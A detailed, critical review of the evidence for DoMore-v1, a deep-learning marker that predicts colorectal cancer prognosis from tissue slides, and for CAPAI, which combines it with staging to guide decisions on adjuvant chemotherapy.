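The slides came from 2,473 patients in four groups. Two groups were from the Norwegian hospitals Akershus (160 patients) and Aker (576). The other two were from the Gloucester Colorectal Cancer Study in England (970) and VICTOR (767), a British trial of the anti-inflammatory drug rofecoxib. The patients were treated between 1988 and 2004. Most had stage II or III cancer, and a few had stage I, in which the tumour has not grown through the bowel's muscle layer.

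For training, the researchers wanted clear examples, so they used only the 828 patients with what they called a distinct outcome:

- **Good outcome:** the patient was under 85 at surgery, had more than six years of follow-up, and had no record of recurrence or death from the cancer.
- **Poor outcome:** the patient was under 85 at surgery and died of the cancer at least 100 days but less than two and a half years afterwards.

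These definitions exclude, for example, patients who died of the cancer after four years and patients who were still alive after their cancer returned. They also depend on good records. Data on recurrence were particularly limited for the Gloucester patients, so some patients labelled good may have had a relapse the researchers did not know about.

The 828 patients yielded about 12 million tiles, 11.6 million of them at 40x. The tiles came from 1,652 scans, about two per patient, because the researchers scanned nearly every slide on two machines. All the tiles from one patient share one outcome, so the networks had only 828 examples from which to learn about prognosis.

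The researchers used the other 1,645 patients for tuning. They saved 21 versions of each network at different points in its training and kept the one that best ranked these patients by survival. They set the thresholds in a similar way, trying every value from 0.01 to 0.99.

Next, they tested the networks on 920 patients from the Gloucester study, using slides that a hospital laboratory in Cheltenham had prepared from different blocks of tumour tissue. After this test they decided to combine the two magnifications. The test shows how well the networks work on another laboratory's slides, but not on new patients. The Gloucester study recruited 1,036 people, and 970 of them had already contributed slides for training or tuning, so at least 854 of the 920 were not new. QUASAR 2 provided the first test on entirely new patients.

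### What follows from training on outcomes

Pathologists did not label the tumours by how aggressive they looked, so their disagreements about grading could not distort the training labels. The networks could also use features that no grading system includes.

Whether a patient dies of bowel cancer also depends on things that a slide doesn't show, such as how completely the surgeon removed the tumour and whether a few cells had already settled in the liver. Two patients whose tumours look identical can therefore have opposite outcomes. This limits how accurate any marker based on slides can be, however good the network.

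Treatment also affects the outcome, but the networks were trained without information about it. Of the 828 training patients, 467 had no adjuvant treatment, 176 had chemotherapy and 11 had radiotherapy alone. The researchers had no treatment record for the remaining 174. Patients cured by surgery alone and patients saved by chemotherapy both counted as good outcomes. If some dangerous tumours respond very well to chemotherapy, the treated patients' good outcomes would have made those tumours look safer than they are.

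The effect is probably modest, since 71% of the patients with a known treatment history had no adjuvant treatment. For most patients, the label therefore reflects how the disease developed after surgery alone. That suits a tool for finding people who can do without chemotherapy. It also means that the training did not reward the networks for distinguishing tumours that respond to the drugs from tumours that do not. They could have learned this difference only if it happened to correlate with survival. To train a network to predict benefit from chemotherapy, researchers would need slides from patients whom a trial had randomly assigned to chemotherapy or observation, and a method that compares the two groups.

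Networks that learn from outcomes can also pick up misleading clues. If one hospital treats sicker patients and stains its slides slightly darker, a network may learn to associate dark staining with a poor outcome. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* warns that validation may not expose such a flaw if the new data contain the same pattern. To reduce this risk, the Oslo researchers balanced good and poor outcomes within each group of patients and each scanner, so that recognising the hospital or the scanner would not help a network predict the outcome. They also varied the colours of the tiles at random during training.

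### What does the marker respond to?

The software's risk class partly reflects the tumour's grade, a feature pathologists have long used. A well-differentiated tumour still forms glands like those of a normal bowel, while a poorly differentiated one has largely lost that structure. In the Gloucester test, Skrede and colleagues compared the marker's classes with the tumours' grades, all of which one experienced pathologist had reviewed.

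| Grade | Good prognosis | Uncertain | Poor prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well differentiated (133 patients) | 101 (76%) | 18 (14%) | 14 (11%) |
| Moderately differentiated (480) | 175 (36%) | 106 (22%) | 199 (41%) |
| Poorly differentiated (292) | 33 (11%) | 36 (12%) | 223 (76%) |

At the two extremes of differentiation, the marker's result matches the pathologist's grade about three times in four. The middle row matters more in practice. More than half the tumours were moderately differentiated, a grade that gives a doctor little information, and the marker divided them between good and poor prognosis.

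The link with grade was much weaker in QUASAR 2, where 76 of the 167 poorly differentiated tumours with a result (46%) were in the good class, compared with 11% in the Gloucester test. One likely reason is that pathologists at many hospitals did the grading, with less consistency than a single specialist. The patients also differed, and the marker put 63% of all QUASAR 2 patients in the good class but only 34% of those in the Gloucester test. The overlap between the Gloucester test patients and the training patients may also have contributed. The marker is related to grade, but the relationship is probably weaker in routine use than in the Gloucester table.

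The marker is only weakly correlated with other features. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, its strongest correlation in QUASAR 2 was with the depth of the tumour, at 0.26. In the poor class, 58% of patients had a pT4 tumour, compared with 29% in the good class. The correlation with the number of affected lymph nodes (pN) was only 0.10. These weak correlations are helpful for combining the marker with staging, because a test that duplicated the pathologist's report would add nothing to it.

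Mutations in BRAF, a gene involved in cell growth, were also more common in the poor class, occurring in 23% of tumours compared with 7% in the good class. The networks had no genetic data, so they must have responded to how these tumours look or to something else associated with the mutations. For example, BRAF mutations are more frequent in tumours on the right side of the bowel, which were also more common in the poor class.

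The software put 30% of patients whose tumours had microsatellite instability, the sign of defective mismatch repair, in the poor class, compared with 23% of those with stable tumours. This is odd, because patients with unstable tumours tend to do better than others. A plausible explanation is that unstable tumours often look poorly differentiated, which is usually a bad sign but less so in this group. If so, the marker overestimates the risk for some of these patients. They need the laboratory test for mismatch repair in any case.

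In QUASAR 2, the 10x networks alone ranked patients as well as the complete marker, with a c-index of 0.677 against 0.674, and the 40x networks reached 0.664. The fine detail of the nuclei, which shows best at 40x, therefore seems to add little to what the networks find at 10x, where the arrangement of cells and glands is easier to see.

### Evidence from another risk score

Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, examined which tissue features are associated with a similar score from a different network. They studied four groups of patients, more than 4,000 people in total, from Germany, Australia and the United States. In almost all the groups, high scores were associated with poor differentiation, deeper tumours and affected lymph nodes. Pathologists in the team also reviewed 160 tumours, the 20 with the highest and the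 20 with the lowest scores in each group. The high-scoring tumours more often showed budding and direct contact between cancer cells and fat cells.

Contact with fat is the most interesting of these findings because pathologists do not routinely report it. It suggests that a network trained only on outcomes can help identify a feature that doctors have overlooked, although Reitsam's team and others had already linked it to poor survival. The share of supporting tissue in the tumour had no significant relationship with the score, and a weak link with dead tissue disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons. These measurements covered only 107 tumours, so they could have missed a modest effect. Genetic and gene-activity subtypes were only loosely related to the score.

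In the American group, Black patients were over-represented among those with high scores. Some of the subgroups were small, and the comparison cannot show whether these patients had more aggressive tumours or the score is biased against them. The same question applies to DoMore-v1, since its training patients all came from Norway and Britain.

Reitsam and colleagues also reported that high-risk and low-risk tumours may differ in their sensitivity to drugs. This would matter greatly for the choice of chemotherapy, but the evidence is indirect because they used software to predict drug response from gene activity in the tumours and did not compare patients who did and did not receive the drugs.

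It is uncertain how far the findings on tissue features apply to DoMore-v1. Poor differentiation is visible throughout a tumour, and its link with the Oslo marker is well documented. Budding and contact with fat occur mainly at the tumour's outer edge. DoMore-v1 discards tiles that cross the outline, so it probably has less information about the edge than about the interior, particularly at 10x, where a tile is half a millimetre wide. If it responds to these two features, it may be detecting accompanying changes further inside the tumour.

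### What remains unexplained

Grade, depth and BRAF status explain only part of how the marker classifies tumours. Skrede and colleagues acknowledge that it uses small-scale features whose biological meaning is unknown, and they describe the "black-box nature" of such networks as a well-known disadvantage. A pathologist who calls a tumour poorly differentiated can point to the missing glands, but DoMore-v1 gives no reason when it classes a patient's prognosis as poor. The doctor has no easy way to tell a correct result from one caused by a fold in the tissue or an unusual stain.

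Kraus and colleagues traced their network's output back to the image and mapped the areas that had influenced it. Their maps of where the cells lay overlapped by 81% with those from standard software. Researchers could investigate DoMore-v1 in a similar way by finding the tiles that raise a patient's score most and showing them to pathologists. This would reveal where the signal comes from, though pathologists might still disagree about what the tiles have in common.

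Outside researchers cannot easily do this themselves. When a peer reviewer of the 2020 study asked for the code and the trained networks, the researchers replied that they could not release them because they were considering a commercial product, but that they had described the methods fully enough for others to apply them. Another group could therefore train a similar network on its own patients, but that network might rely on different features, so studying it would not show what DoMore-v1 responds to.

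## How well does the marker predict death from the cancer?

In the marker's first test on entirely new patients, those the software placed in the poor class died of colorectal cancer at almost four times the rate of those in the good class. The patients had taken part in QUASAR 2, a trial at 170 hospitals in seven countries. The trial compared capecitabine chemotherapy alone with capecitabine plus bevacizumab, a drug that hinders blood vessel growth. Bevacizumab made no difference to survival, so Skrede and colleagues analysed all the patients together.

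### The QUASAR 2 test

The researchers scanned the slides and outlined the tumours without knowing who had died. They last changed the written protocol in March 2019, before anyone could connect slides with outcomes. The protocol specified one main analysis for each scanner, cancer-specific survival by class. Fixing the analysis in advance is a strength, because a team that tries many thresholds and reports the best one can make a weak marker look good.

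The test included 1,122 patients, 402 with stage II cancer and 720 with stage III. Their median age was 65, about five years younger than the patients in the training data, and half of them had more than 4.6 years of follow-up. QUASAR 2 admitted stage II patients only if they had high-risk features, and everyone had to be fit enough to live at least five more years if the cancer was left out of account. The group therefore excludes frail patients and stage II patients without high-risk features, both of whom hospitals treat routinely. Most stage III patients today would also get oxaliplatin, which the trial did not assign to anyone.

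Using images from the main scanner, the software classified 704 of 1,110 patients (63%) as good prognosis, 136 (12%) as uncertain and 270 (24%) as poor. The hazard ratio for death from the cancer was 3.84 (95% confidence interval 2.72 to 5.43) for poor compared with good, and 1.89 (1.14 to 3.15) for uncertain compared with good. The risk therefore rose from good to uncertain to poor, as expected, and the difference between good and poor is very unlikely to be due to chance.

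The marker is less impressive at ranking individual patients. Its c-index of 0.674 means it put about two in three pairs of patients in the right order. Skrede and colleagues also analysed only the clearest cases: 67 patients who died of the cancer within two and a half years and 105 who were free of it after six years. Even among these patients, the marker ranked a random pair correctly 71% of the time.

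### What "poor prognosis" means for a patient

In the poor class, 19% of patients died of the cancer within three years. This is the positive predictive value, the share of patients with a positive test who later have the event. It falls to 17% if the uncertain class also counts as positive.

Sensitivity, the share of deaths that the test picks up, was 52% when only the poor class counted as positive and 69% when the uncertain class was added. The accepted manuscript of the 2020 study swaps these two figures. That must be a mistake, because counting more patients as positive cannot lower sensitivity, and the class sizes fit the corrected order.

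Together, the published percentages imply that about 90 in every 1,000 of these patients died of the cancer within three years. They fell roughly as follows:

- about 630 patients were in the good class, and 28 of them died of the cancer (4%);
- about 125 were in the uncertain class, and 15 died (12%);
- about 245 were in the poor class, and 47 died (19%).

Patients in the poor class have about twice the average risk of dying from the cancer, but four in five had not died of it after three years. "Poor" means that a patient's risk is high compared with other patients, though someone who reads it on a report could easily take it for a forecast of death. Almost half of all early deaths occurred outside the poor class. Nearly a third of all early deaths occurred in the good class, because that class is so large.

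The positive predictive value also depends on how common death from the cancer is in the group tested. If the software had the same sensitivity and specificity in a group of stage II patients of whom 4% would die from the cancer within three years, only about 9% of those in the poor class would die from it in that time.

Three years is a short time for this disease. Some patients live for years after the cancer returns, and they count as survivors here. However, the calculation leaves out patients who were alive but had less than three years of follow-up, which slightly raises the death rates. Everyone in QUASAR 2 had chemotherapy, so the 4% in the good class is the risk that remained after treatment. The trial cannot show how these patients would have fared without the drugs, a question researchers later studied in untreated Dutch patients.

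### What the marker adds to the pathologist's report

Tumours in the poor class had more often grown deep, so part of the marker's result repeats what the pathologist already knows. To measure what the marker adds, Skrede and colleagues put it into a model with the four established features that predicted death in this trial. Each adjusted ratio from the model compares patients who are alike in the other features.

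| Comparison in QUASAR 2 | Hazard ratio | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Marker: poor against good | 3.84 | 3.04 |
| pN2 against pN0 | 6.18 | 5.94 |
| pN1 against pN0 | 1.49 | 1.84 |
| pT4 against pT3 | 2.19 | 1.75 |
| Cancer in lymph vessels | 1.87 | 1.66 |
| Cancer in veins | 1.48 | 1.07 |

The marker keeps most of its predictive strength after adjustment (confidence interval 2.07 to 4.47), which is the best evidence that the slide contains prognostic information missing from the staging report. The adjustment is incomplete because the researchers included only features that were statistically significant on their own. BRAF mutations, which are more common in the poor class, narrowly missed significance and were included only in the stage III model.

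The pathologist's count of affected lymph nodes is still the strongest single predictor in the table. Skrede and colleagues describe the marker as on a par with pN staging in analyses within each stage. That is fair in stage III, where the adjusted ratio was 2.95 for the marker and 3.31 for pN2 against pN1. Across both stages, having four or more affected nodes raised the death rate about twice as much as being in the poor class.

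The pathologist's grade, by contrast, did not significantly predict death in this trial, though a single expert grading every tumour might have done better.

**Stage II.** Among stage II patients, the hazard ratio between poor and good was 2.71. The confidence interval was wide (1.25 to 5.86) because few of them died. The marker was the only feature tested that significantly predicted death. Even pT4, the main reason for giving chemotherapy in stage II, made no difference (hazard ratio 1.02). The trial's entry criteria may explain this. Stage II patients with a pT3 tumour could join only if they had another high-risk feature, so the pT3 patients in QUASAR 2 were probably at higher risk than pT3 patients in general. For the same reason, the stage II result provides little evidence about patients with no high-risk features, but doctors do not normally give them chemotherapy.

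In stage III, the ratio was 4.09 (2.77 to 6.03) before adjustment. The marker also separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients, both among those with one to three affected nodes and among those with four or more, although the researchers had not planned these two analyses in advance.

A further calculation suggests that the marker improves on staging mainly by recognising patients who will do well. The researchers predicted each patient's five-year survival from the detailed stage, then added the marker's class and checked whether the prediction moved in the right direction. Among patients who did not die of the cancer, the predicted risk went down far more often than up, by a margin of 58 percentage points. Among those who did, it went up only slightly more often than down, by 3 points (confidence interval −13 to 20), so the marker worsened the staging estimate about as often as it corrected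 it. The method counts tiny shifts the same as large ones, so it doesn't measure the size of the improvement. On this evidence, the marker seems better suited to sparing people chemotherapy than to choosing who needs stronger drugs.

### CAPAI: combining the marker with staging

Since the marker and the staging report each carry information the other lacks, the obvious next step was to use both. Kleppe, Skrede and colleagues (2022), in *A clinical decision support system optimising adjuvant chemotherapy for colorectal cancers*, built the combination now called CAPAI. They began with 997 patients in Norway and the UK who had stage II or III cancer and no visible tumour left after surgery, and sorted them by four things:

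- whether the tumour was pT4 or had grown less deeply;
- whether the nodes were pN0, pN1 or pN2;
- whether the pathologist had examined more than 12 nodes, which they ignored for pN2;
- whether the marker gave a good, uncertain or poor prognosis.

This makes 30 possible subgroups. The researchers estimated cancer-specific survival in each subgroup and used the estimates to sort them into low, intermediate and high risk. According to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, low risk meant three-year survival above 90% and high risk meant survival below 70%. For example, staging puts all patients with a pT3 tumour, one to three affected nodes and 15 nodes examined into a single subgroup. The marker divides that subgroup into three, which can end up in different risk groups.

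CAPAI is thus a look-up table, and a doctor can see which of the four entries put a patient in a group. But the table is based on small numbers of patients. The 997 patients were spread over 30 subgroups, an average of 33 each, and rare combinations must have had far fewer.

The validation used 1,075 patients, again from QUASAR 2. The combined rule had not been developed on these patients, but the slide marker had already been shown to work in the same trial in 2020. The 2022 study therefore tests the combination and is not a second independent confirmation of the marker.

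Kleppe and colleagues also sorted the same patients by a scheme that left out the marker and was meant to reflect current guidelines. This scheme counted patients as low risk only if they had a pT3 tumour, no affected nodes and more than 12 nodes examined. Stage III patients with pT4 or pN2 were high risk, and everyone else was intermediate. The ASCO Post's *New Risk Stratification System* gives the results for both schemes.

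| | CAPAI | Guideline staging |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk:** share of patients | 41% | 13% |
| Three-year cancer-specific survival | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| **Intermediate risk:** share of patients | 32% | 57% |
| Three-year cancer-specific survival | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Hazard ratio against low risk | 3.06 | 1.13 |
| **High risk:** share of patients | 27% | 30% |
| Three-year cancer-specific survival | 77.6% | 79.6% |
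| Hazard ratio against low risk | 10.71 | 6.12 |

CAPAI puts three times as many patients in the low-risk group as the guidelines do, and these patients do about as well as the guidelines' low-risk group. It moved 325 patients into the low-risk group, 284 from intermediate risk and 41 from high risk. Judging by the totals, it also moved 22 patients out of the guidelines' low-risk group.

The contrast between 41% and 13% is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary hospital. QUASAR 2 excluded stage II patients without high-risk features, who make up much of the guideline's low-risk group in routine care. If those patients were included, staging alone would identify more people at low risk, leaving fewer for the marker to add.

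Over three years, CAPAI separates high-risk patients from the rest only slightly better than guideline staging, which a hospital can do from the pathologist's report. Guideline staging puts 30% of patients at high risk, and the other 70% have an average three-year survival of about 96%. CAPAI puts 27% at high risk, and the other 73% also have an average of about 96%.

The marker is useful among the remaining 70% or so of patients. Guideline staging barely separates them, with a hazard ratio of 1.13 between intermediate and low risk, compared with 3.06 (1.73 to 5.42) for CAPAI. Most of the difference between CAPAI's groups seems to appear late. After three years, 5.2% of its intermediate group had died of the cancer, compared with 2.8% of its low-risk group, which is less than twice as many. For the hazard ratio to be about 3 over the whole follow-up, the two groups must have moved further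 apart afterwards, so the three-year figures alone understate the intermediate group's risk.

Survival in the high-risk group was also better than the rule's limit would suggest, at 77.6% rather than below 70%. This is not very surprising, because trial patients are fitter than average and all of these had chemotherapy. But it means that CAPAI's ranking of patients carries over to a new group more reliably than the survival figure for each category. A doctor who wants to give a patient a survival percentage needs one from similar patients.

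Kleppe and colleagues conclude that avoiding chemotherapy "might be safe" for the low-risk patients. This is uncertain because all 445 of them had taken capecitabine, a chemotherapy drug.

### Where the ratio above 10 comes from

In QUASAR 2, the hazard ratio was 10.71 for CAPAI, 3.84 for the marker alone and 6.12 for guideline staging alone. Because hazard ratios multiply, adding the marker raised the staging ratio by about 75%. This figure is only a rough guide, because the groups differ in size and the confidence intervals overlap widely (6.39 to 17.93 for CAPAI and 3.09 to 12.10 for staging).

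Any rule that combines several predictors will produce a large ratio between the death rates of its highest and lowest groups, because patients in the highest group have several bad signs and those in the lowest have almost none. Staging alone can produce such a ratio. In the adjusted model from 2020, a patient with a pT4 tumour and pN2 nodes has 1.75 × 5.94, or 10.4, times the death rate of a patient with pT3 and pN0, even if the marker puts both in the same class.

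The adjusted ratio of 3.04 is the most suitable measure of the marker's own contribution. That would be a good result for any new test in this disease, but it is less than a third of the number the publicity tends to quote. An announcement in Scientist Live cited both the 2020 and 2022 papers as evidence for Histotype Px Colorectal, although the 2022 paper tested the combination.

### Other scanners and other laboratories

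A model trained on images can fail on new ones that look different, because laboratories cut and stain tissue differently and scanners reproduce colours differently. The Oslo researchers scanned every QUASAR 2 slide with both an Aperio AT2, which gave the results above, and a NanoZoomer XR.

| | Aperio AT2 | NanoZoomer XR |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the good class | 63% | 53% |
| Patients in the poor class | 24% | 35% |
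| c-index | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| Hazard ratio, poor against good | 3.84 | 3.39 |
| The same, adjusted | 3.04 | 2.46 |
| The same in stage II, unadjusted | 2.71 | 4.00 |
| The same in stage III, unadjusted | 4.09 | 3.20 |

The scores from the two scanners correlate at 0.956, and the software ranks patients equally well on both, so Skrede and colleagues report that the prognostic information is similar. For a single patient, though, the first two rows matter more. The NanoZoomer gives slightly higher scores, which pushes many borderline patients over the fixed thresholds and increases the poor class from 270 patients to 393. At least one patient in ten would get a different class from the same glass slide if the hospital used the other scanner.

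The c-index cannot detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rose by the same amount, the c-index would stay the same, but more patients would fall into the poor class. A hospital would need to check the thresholds on its own equipment before using the classes to decide on treatment.

The marker also looks stronger in stage III on the Aperio scanner but in stage II on the NanoZoomer. The patients and their outcomes are the same, so the difference between stages is most likely noise, and neither scanner's results show that the marker works better in one stage than in the other.

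This was a fairly easy test, because the networks had been trained on images from both scanners. A third make of scanner could shift the scores further. The researchers call standardisation an unsolved problem and suggest that specialised laboratories offer the test first, handling, staining and scanning every slide the same way.

The effect of slide preparation is harder to judge from these studies. The Oslo institute cut and stained the QUASAR 2 slides itself, as it had for three of the four groups in the training data, so only the patients were new. In the earlier Gloucester test, another laboratory prepared the slides, but most of the patients were also in the training data. The c-index was 0.695, a little higher than in QUASAR 2. This is encouraging about the staining, but the overlap in patients may have raised the result. Neither test combined new patients with slides from a new laboratory,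 as every hospital that adopts the software will.

Scientist Live reported an agreement under which Ohio State University, in the United States, would install the software and test it retrospectively on its own patients with stage II and III disease. The company's chief executive said the data would also support its efforts to enter the American market. CORDIS lists two conference abstracts from this work, published by Vidya Arole and colleagues in 2024 and 2025, but no full paper. Sepp De Raedt, one of the two lead authors of the 2020 study, co-authored both abstracts, so the evaluation is not fully independent of the developers.

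An abstract has little room to explain how a team chose its patients, how many slides failed or how it set the thresholds for a new scanner, and those details matter most in judging whether the marker would work at another hospital. The American abstracts also cover only colon cancer. In QUASAR 2, 165 of the 1,122 patients had rectal cancer, so there is less evidence on the marker for that disease. Researchers in Japan and the Netherlands have studied the marker in other groups of patients, together with blood tests for tumour DNA.

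## How do low-risk patients fare without chemotherapy?

Researchers in Utrecht and Oslo have tested CAPAI on Dutch patients who had surgery for colon cancer but no chemotherapy. In the low-risk group, 93.7% had not died of the cancer after three years. The figure for low-risk patients in QUASAR 2 was 97.2%, but all of them had taken capecitabine.

### Why survival after treatment is not enough

Suppose 97 of 100 low-risk patients are alive three years after surgery and chemotherapy. Surgery alone may have been enough for all 97, in which case the drugs only caused side effects. Or only 90 might have survived with surgery alone, and chemotherapy saved the other seven. Doctors would see the same 97% survival rate in both cases, but in the second, leaving out chemotherapy would have led to seven more deaths.

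A marker tested only on treated patients could mislead doctors. As with the training data, aggressive tumours that respond well to chemotherapy could look low-risk, and patients with those tumours would be harmed most by skipping it.

The same problem affects other ways of finding low-risk patients. Franken (2026), a doctoral thesis from Utrecht, studied stage III patients who all had chemotherapy after surgery. Franken combined a blood test for tumour DNA with the stage and the amount of supporting tissue in the tumour to identify a low-risk group. This group made up a third of the patients, and only 3% of them relapsed within three years. Franken does not conclude that they could have done without chemotherapy, and suggests checking whether the risk is also low in a control group that did not have it.

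### The Dutch study

Fit patients who have had no chemotherapy are hard to find because guidelines recommend it for most people with stage III disease. The Netherlands was a good place to find them because doctors there use chemotherapy sparingly. In stage II, according to Franken, the Dutch guideline advises it for pT4 tumours with working mismatch repair, whereas the European and American guidelines also recommend it for several other features. The country also has a national cancer registry and pathology archive, so researchers can identify untreated patients, trace their outcomes and retrieve their slides.

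Bakker, Franken and colleagues (2025), in *Prognostic value of the combined analysis of pathologists and artificial intelligence (CAPAI)*, used both. They looked for patients who had surgery between 2015 and 2019 for stage III colon cancer or for high-risk stage II, which here meant a pT4 tumour. The surgeon must have removed the whole tumour, with no cancer cells at the cut edges. Patients also had to be under 70 and in good general health, and to have had no chemotherapy before or after the operation. The age and health limits matter because doctors often withhold chemotherapy from frail patients, who tend to do worse for other reasons.

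The interim analysis, which Bakker presented in October 2025, covered 453 patients from 65 hospitals. The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology-AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification* reports that 88 had high-risk stage II disease, 272 low-risk stage III and 93 high-risk stage III. DoMore-v1, which uses only the slides, classified the prognosis as good in 251 patients, uncertain in 55 and poor in 147. The CAPAI groups combine this classification with the pathologist's findings.

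| CAPAI group | Patients | Three-year cancer-specific survival (95% confidence interval) | Hazard ratio against low risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 215 (47%) | 93.7% (90.5–97.1%) | – |
| Intermediate risk | 156 (34%) | 87.5% (82.3–93.1%) | 2.1 (1.0–4.3) |
| High risk | 82 (18%) | 60.4% (50.4–72.5%) | 7.9 (4.1–15.2) |
| All patients | 453 | 85.9% (82.6–89.2%) | – |

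CAPAI therefore also clearly separates low-risk from high-risk patients among those who received no chemotherapy. The hazard ratio of 7.9 is lower than the 10.71 in QUASAR 2, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Unlike in QUASAR 2, survival met the developers' limits for both the low-risk group (above 90%) and the high-risk group (below 70%).

The result is clearest for the high-risk group, where about two in five patients died of the cancer within three years. The difference between the low-risk and intermediate-risk groups is less certain, because the confidence interval for the hazard ratio starts at 1.0, a value that would mean no difference.

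This was also a harder test of the software than QUASAR 2, because the Dutch researchers used slides that hospitals had made for diagnosis, whereas the Oslo institute had prepared the QUASAR 2 slides itself. There were an average of seven patients per hospital, so a single laboratory's staining is unlikely to explain the result. However, the researchers scanned all the slides centrally, so the study provides little evidence of how well the software works with each hospital's own scanner.

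The patients in the Dutch study were also relevant to the treatment decision, since all of them had a pT4 tumour, affected nodes or both. The guideline scheme that Kleppe and colleagues used for comparison would therefore have classified none of them as low-risk, but CAPAI classified 215 as low-risk.

It is harder to tell how much the slide marker contributed to this, because Bakker and colleagues do not report survival by DoMore-v1 class or by stage alone. Patients with low-risk stage III disease already do better than average, and they made up 60% of the group. If survival among all such patients was, say, 91%, using the marker to select those with the best prognosis would have raised that figure by only a few percentage points. The hazard ratios are also unadjusted, so they measure the effect of marker and stage combined, not the marker's own contribution.

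### Why did these patients have no chemotherapy?

All 453 patients seemed fit enough for chemotherapy and had a reason to have it. oncologie.nu reports that the researchers assumed the patients had declined it themselves. Patients are more likely to decline when their doctor describes the outlook as good. If that happened here, the untreated patients would be healthier or have less dangerous tumours than other patients in the same CAPAI group, and 93.7% would be too high for low-risk patients in general.

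The mix of stages suggests some selection. Only 93 of the 365 stage III patients (25%) were in the high-risk group by stage, compared with 41% in the IDEA trials. The comparison is rough because trial patients differ from those in ordinary hospitals, but it fits the idea that patients with more advanced disease usually accepted chemotherapy.

Selection by stage causes little bias here, because CAPAI includes the stage. A low-risk patient in the study has broadly the same combination of pT, pN and slide result as a low-risk patient elsewhere. More bias comes from factors that doctors consider but CAPAI leaves out, such as a perforated bowel or cancer in the blood vessels. Even within pN1, a patient with one affected node may be more willing to skip chemotherapy than a patient with three.

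The bias could also be pessimistic, since some patients may have missed chemotherapy because they recovered slowly from the operation, and these patients might do worse than average. Without the reasons for each decision, we can't tell which effect was larger, though the low share of advanced disease makes an optimistic bias more likely.

### What 93.7% leaves out

The researchers counted a death only if the patient was known to have had a recurrence. Patients who had relapsed but were still alive counted as survivors, so the share who relapsed must be higher than the 6.3% of low-risk patients who died, possibly much higher. In IDEA, about 30% of patients had relapsed or died after five years, but only 17% had died. At the same ratio, about 11% of the low-risk Dutch patients would have relapsed or died. The share could be larger, because the Dutch patients were assessed at three years, when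 more of those who have relapsed are still alive than at five.

Recurrence matters to patients even if they survive it, since it can mean another operation or months of chemotherapy for cancer that has spread. There is still a case for counting deaths, because surgeons can cure some recurrences and a patient who skipped chemotherapy the first time can have it later. But most trials of adjuvant chemotherapy also report disease-free survival, and a patient deciding whether to skip treatment would want both figures.

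The definition could also miss some deaths from the cancer. Someone who declines chemotherapy may decline follow-up scans too, and if they die before a doctor records a recurrence, their death does not count as a death from the cancer.

Three years of follow-up is too short to capture all the deaths. In QUASAR, chemotherapy prevented recurrences mainly in the first two years, so most of the relapses it could have prevented in the Dutch patients had probably happened by year three. But deaths from those relapses can come much later. Longer follow-up should be possible, since even patients who had surgery at the end of 2019 were almost six years past it when Bakker presented the results.

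The small number of patients also limits the evidence. Survival of 93.7% among 215 people corresponds to 13 or 14 deaths. The confidence interval reaches down to 90.5%, so the data are compatible with almost one low-risk patient in ten dying of the cancer within three years. The interval accounts only for chance, not for selection or for deaths that the definition missed.

The figures also apply only to fairly young and healthy people with colon cancer. The study did not include patients over 70, for whom the benefit of chemotherapy is least certain, or patients with rectal cancer.

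### The discussant's response

Arsela Prelaj, an oncologist at the national cancer institute in Milan, commented on the Dutch work as an invited outside expert at a medical congress. Prelaj called the work "fantastic" and CAPAI a "breakthrough" in collaboration between AI and pathologists, The ASCO Post reported. Prelaj argued that combining the software with the pathologist's findings makes the result easier to interpret. This is true of CAPAI's look-up table, but the slide class entered into the table is no easier to interpret.

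According to the same report, Prelaj said the study confirmed that about 47% of untreated patients could be spared chemotherapy. The data don't establish that. The study found that 47% of the patients were in a group with good survival, but it included no treated patients, so it couldn't test whether chemotherapy would have improved that survival.

Prelaj also listed several weaknesses. The main one was selection bias, because doctors may have withheld chemotherapy from patients who seemed at low risk. The study was also retrospective, meaning the researchers chose the patients and ran the test years after the treatment decisions. In a prospective study, they would set the rules first and then follow new patients.

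Another objection was that CAPAI uses no molecular information, such as tumour DNA in the blood or mutations in the RAS and BRAF genes. Mismatch repair status may be the most important omission for this study. Patients with defective mismatch repair tend to do better, so they would have raised the survival figures if they were over-represented among the untreated patients. Bakker and colleagues do not report how many patients had this defect.

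Prelaj's doubts about whether the results apply outside Scandinavia and the Netherlands are only partly justified. QUASAR 2 recruited in seven countries, and both the marker and CAPAI were developed partly with data from British patients. However, the Dutch study is the main test of CAPAI in patients who had no chemotherapy, and untreated patients may differ in health systems that offer chemotherapy more readily.

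Prelaj said a forthcoming ESMO framework for AI biomarkers would require prospective validation of tests that inform treatment decisions. Until then, CAPAI could help choose which patients to monitor with blood tests for tumour DNA, which would limit the cost of that testing.

The researchers write in their abstract that using CAPAI prospectively could help low-risk patients avoid chemotherapy and allow doctors to intensify treatment for high-risk patients. Bakker told the congress that CAPAI must be validated prospectively before clinical use. The case for intensifying treatment has less support, because a study without treated patients cannot show that high-risk patients would respond to it.

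In its project report to the EU, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, DoMore Diagnostics acknowledges that advising a patient to forgo chemotherapy takes much more evidence than adding a new treatment. The company is closely involved in producing that evidence. Seven of the Dutch abstract's 17 authors work for it or own shares in it, though the lead and senior authors, both from Utrecht, report no ties to it.

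### The comparison still to come

By early December 2026, the Utrecht group did not appear to have published results for the full cohort, the comparison with treated patients or the planned intervention study. CORDIS lists a manuscript on the Dutch patients among the documents the project has to deliver, but not among its publications. The manuscript's title also calls the marker a "predictive biomarker". In February 2026, Franken's thesis mentioned results still to come from the work with DoMore Diagnostics and listed a €675,000 grant for research on the marker's "prognostic and predictive value".

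Bakker and colleagues are assembling a "balanced cohort" of patients who had chemotherapy to compare with the untreated patients. This generally means choosing or weighting the treated patients so that the two groups are similar in features such as age and stage. Balancing can correct for differences recorded in the registry, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient will do well.

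The treated patients will have had different amounts of chemotherapy, because the Dutch guideline shortened CAPOX from six months to three in 2017. This should not distort the comparison much, since Franken found five-year survival of 81% among patients treated before the change and 80% among those treated after. The shorter course also caused less nerve damage, so skipping chemotherapy now spares a Dutch patient less harm than it did when the course lasted six months.

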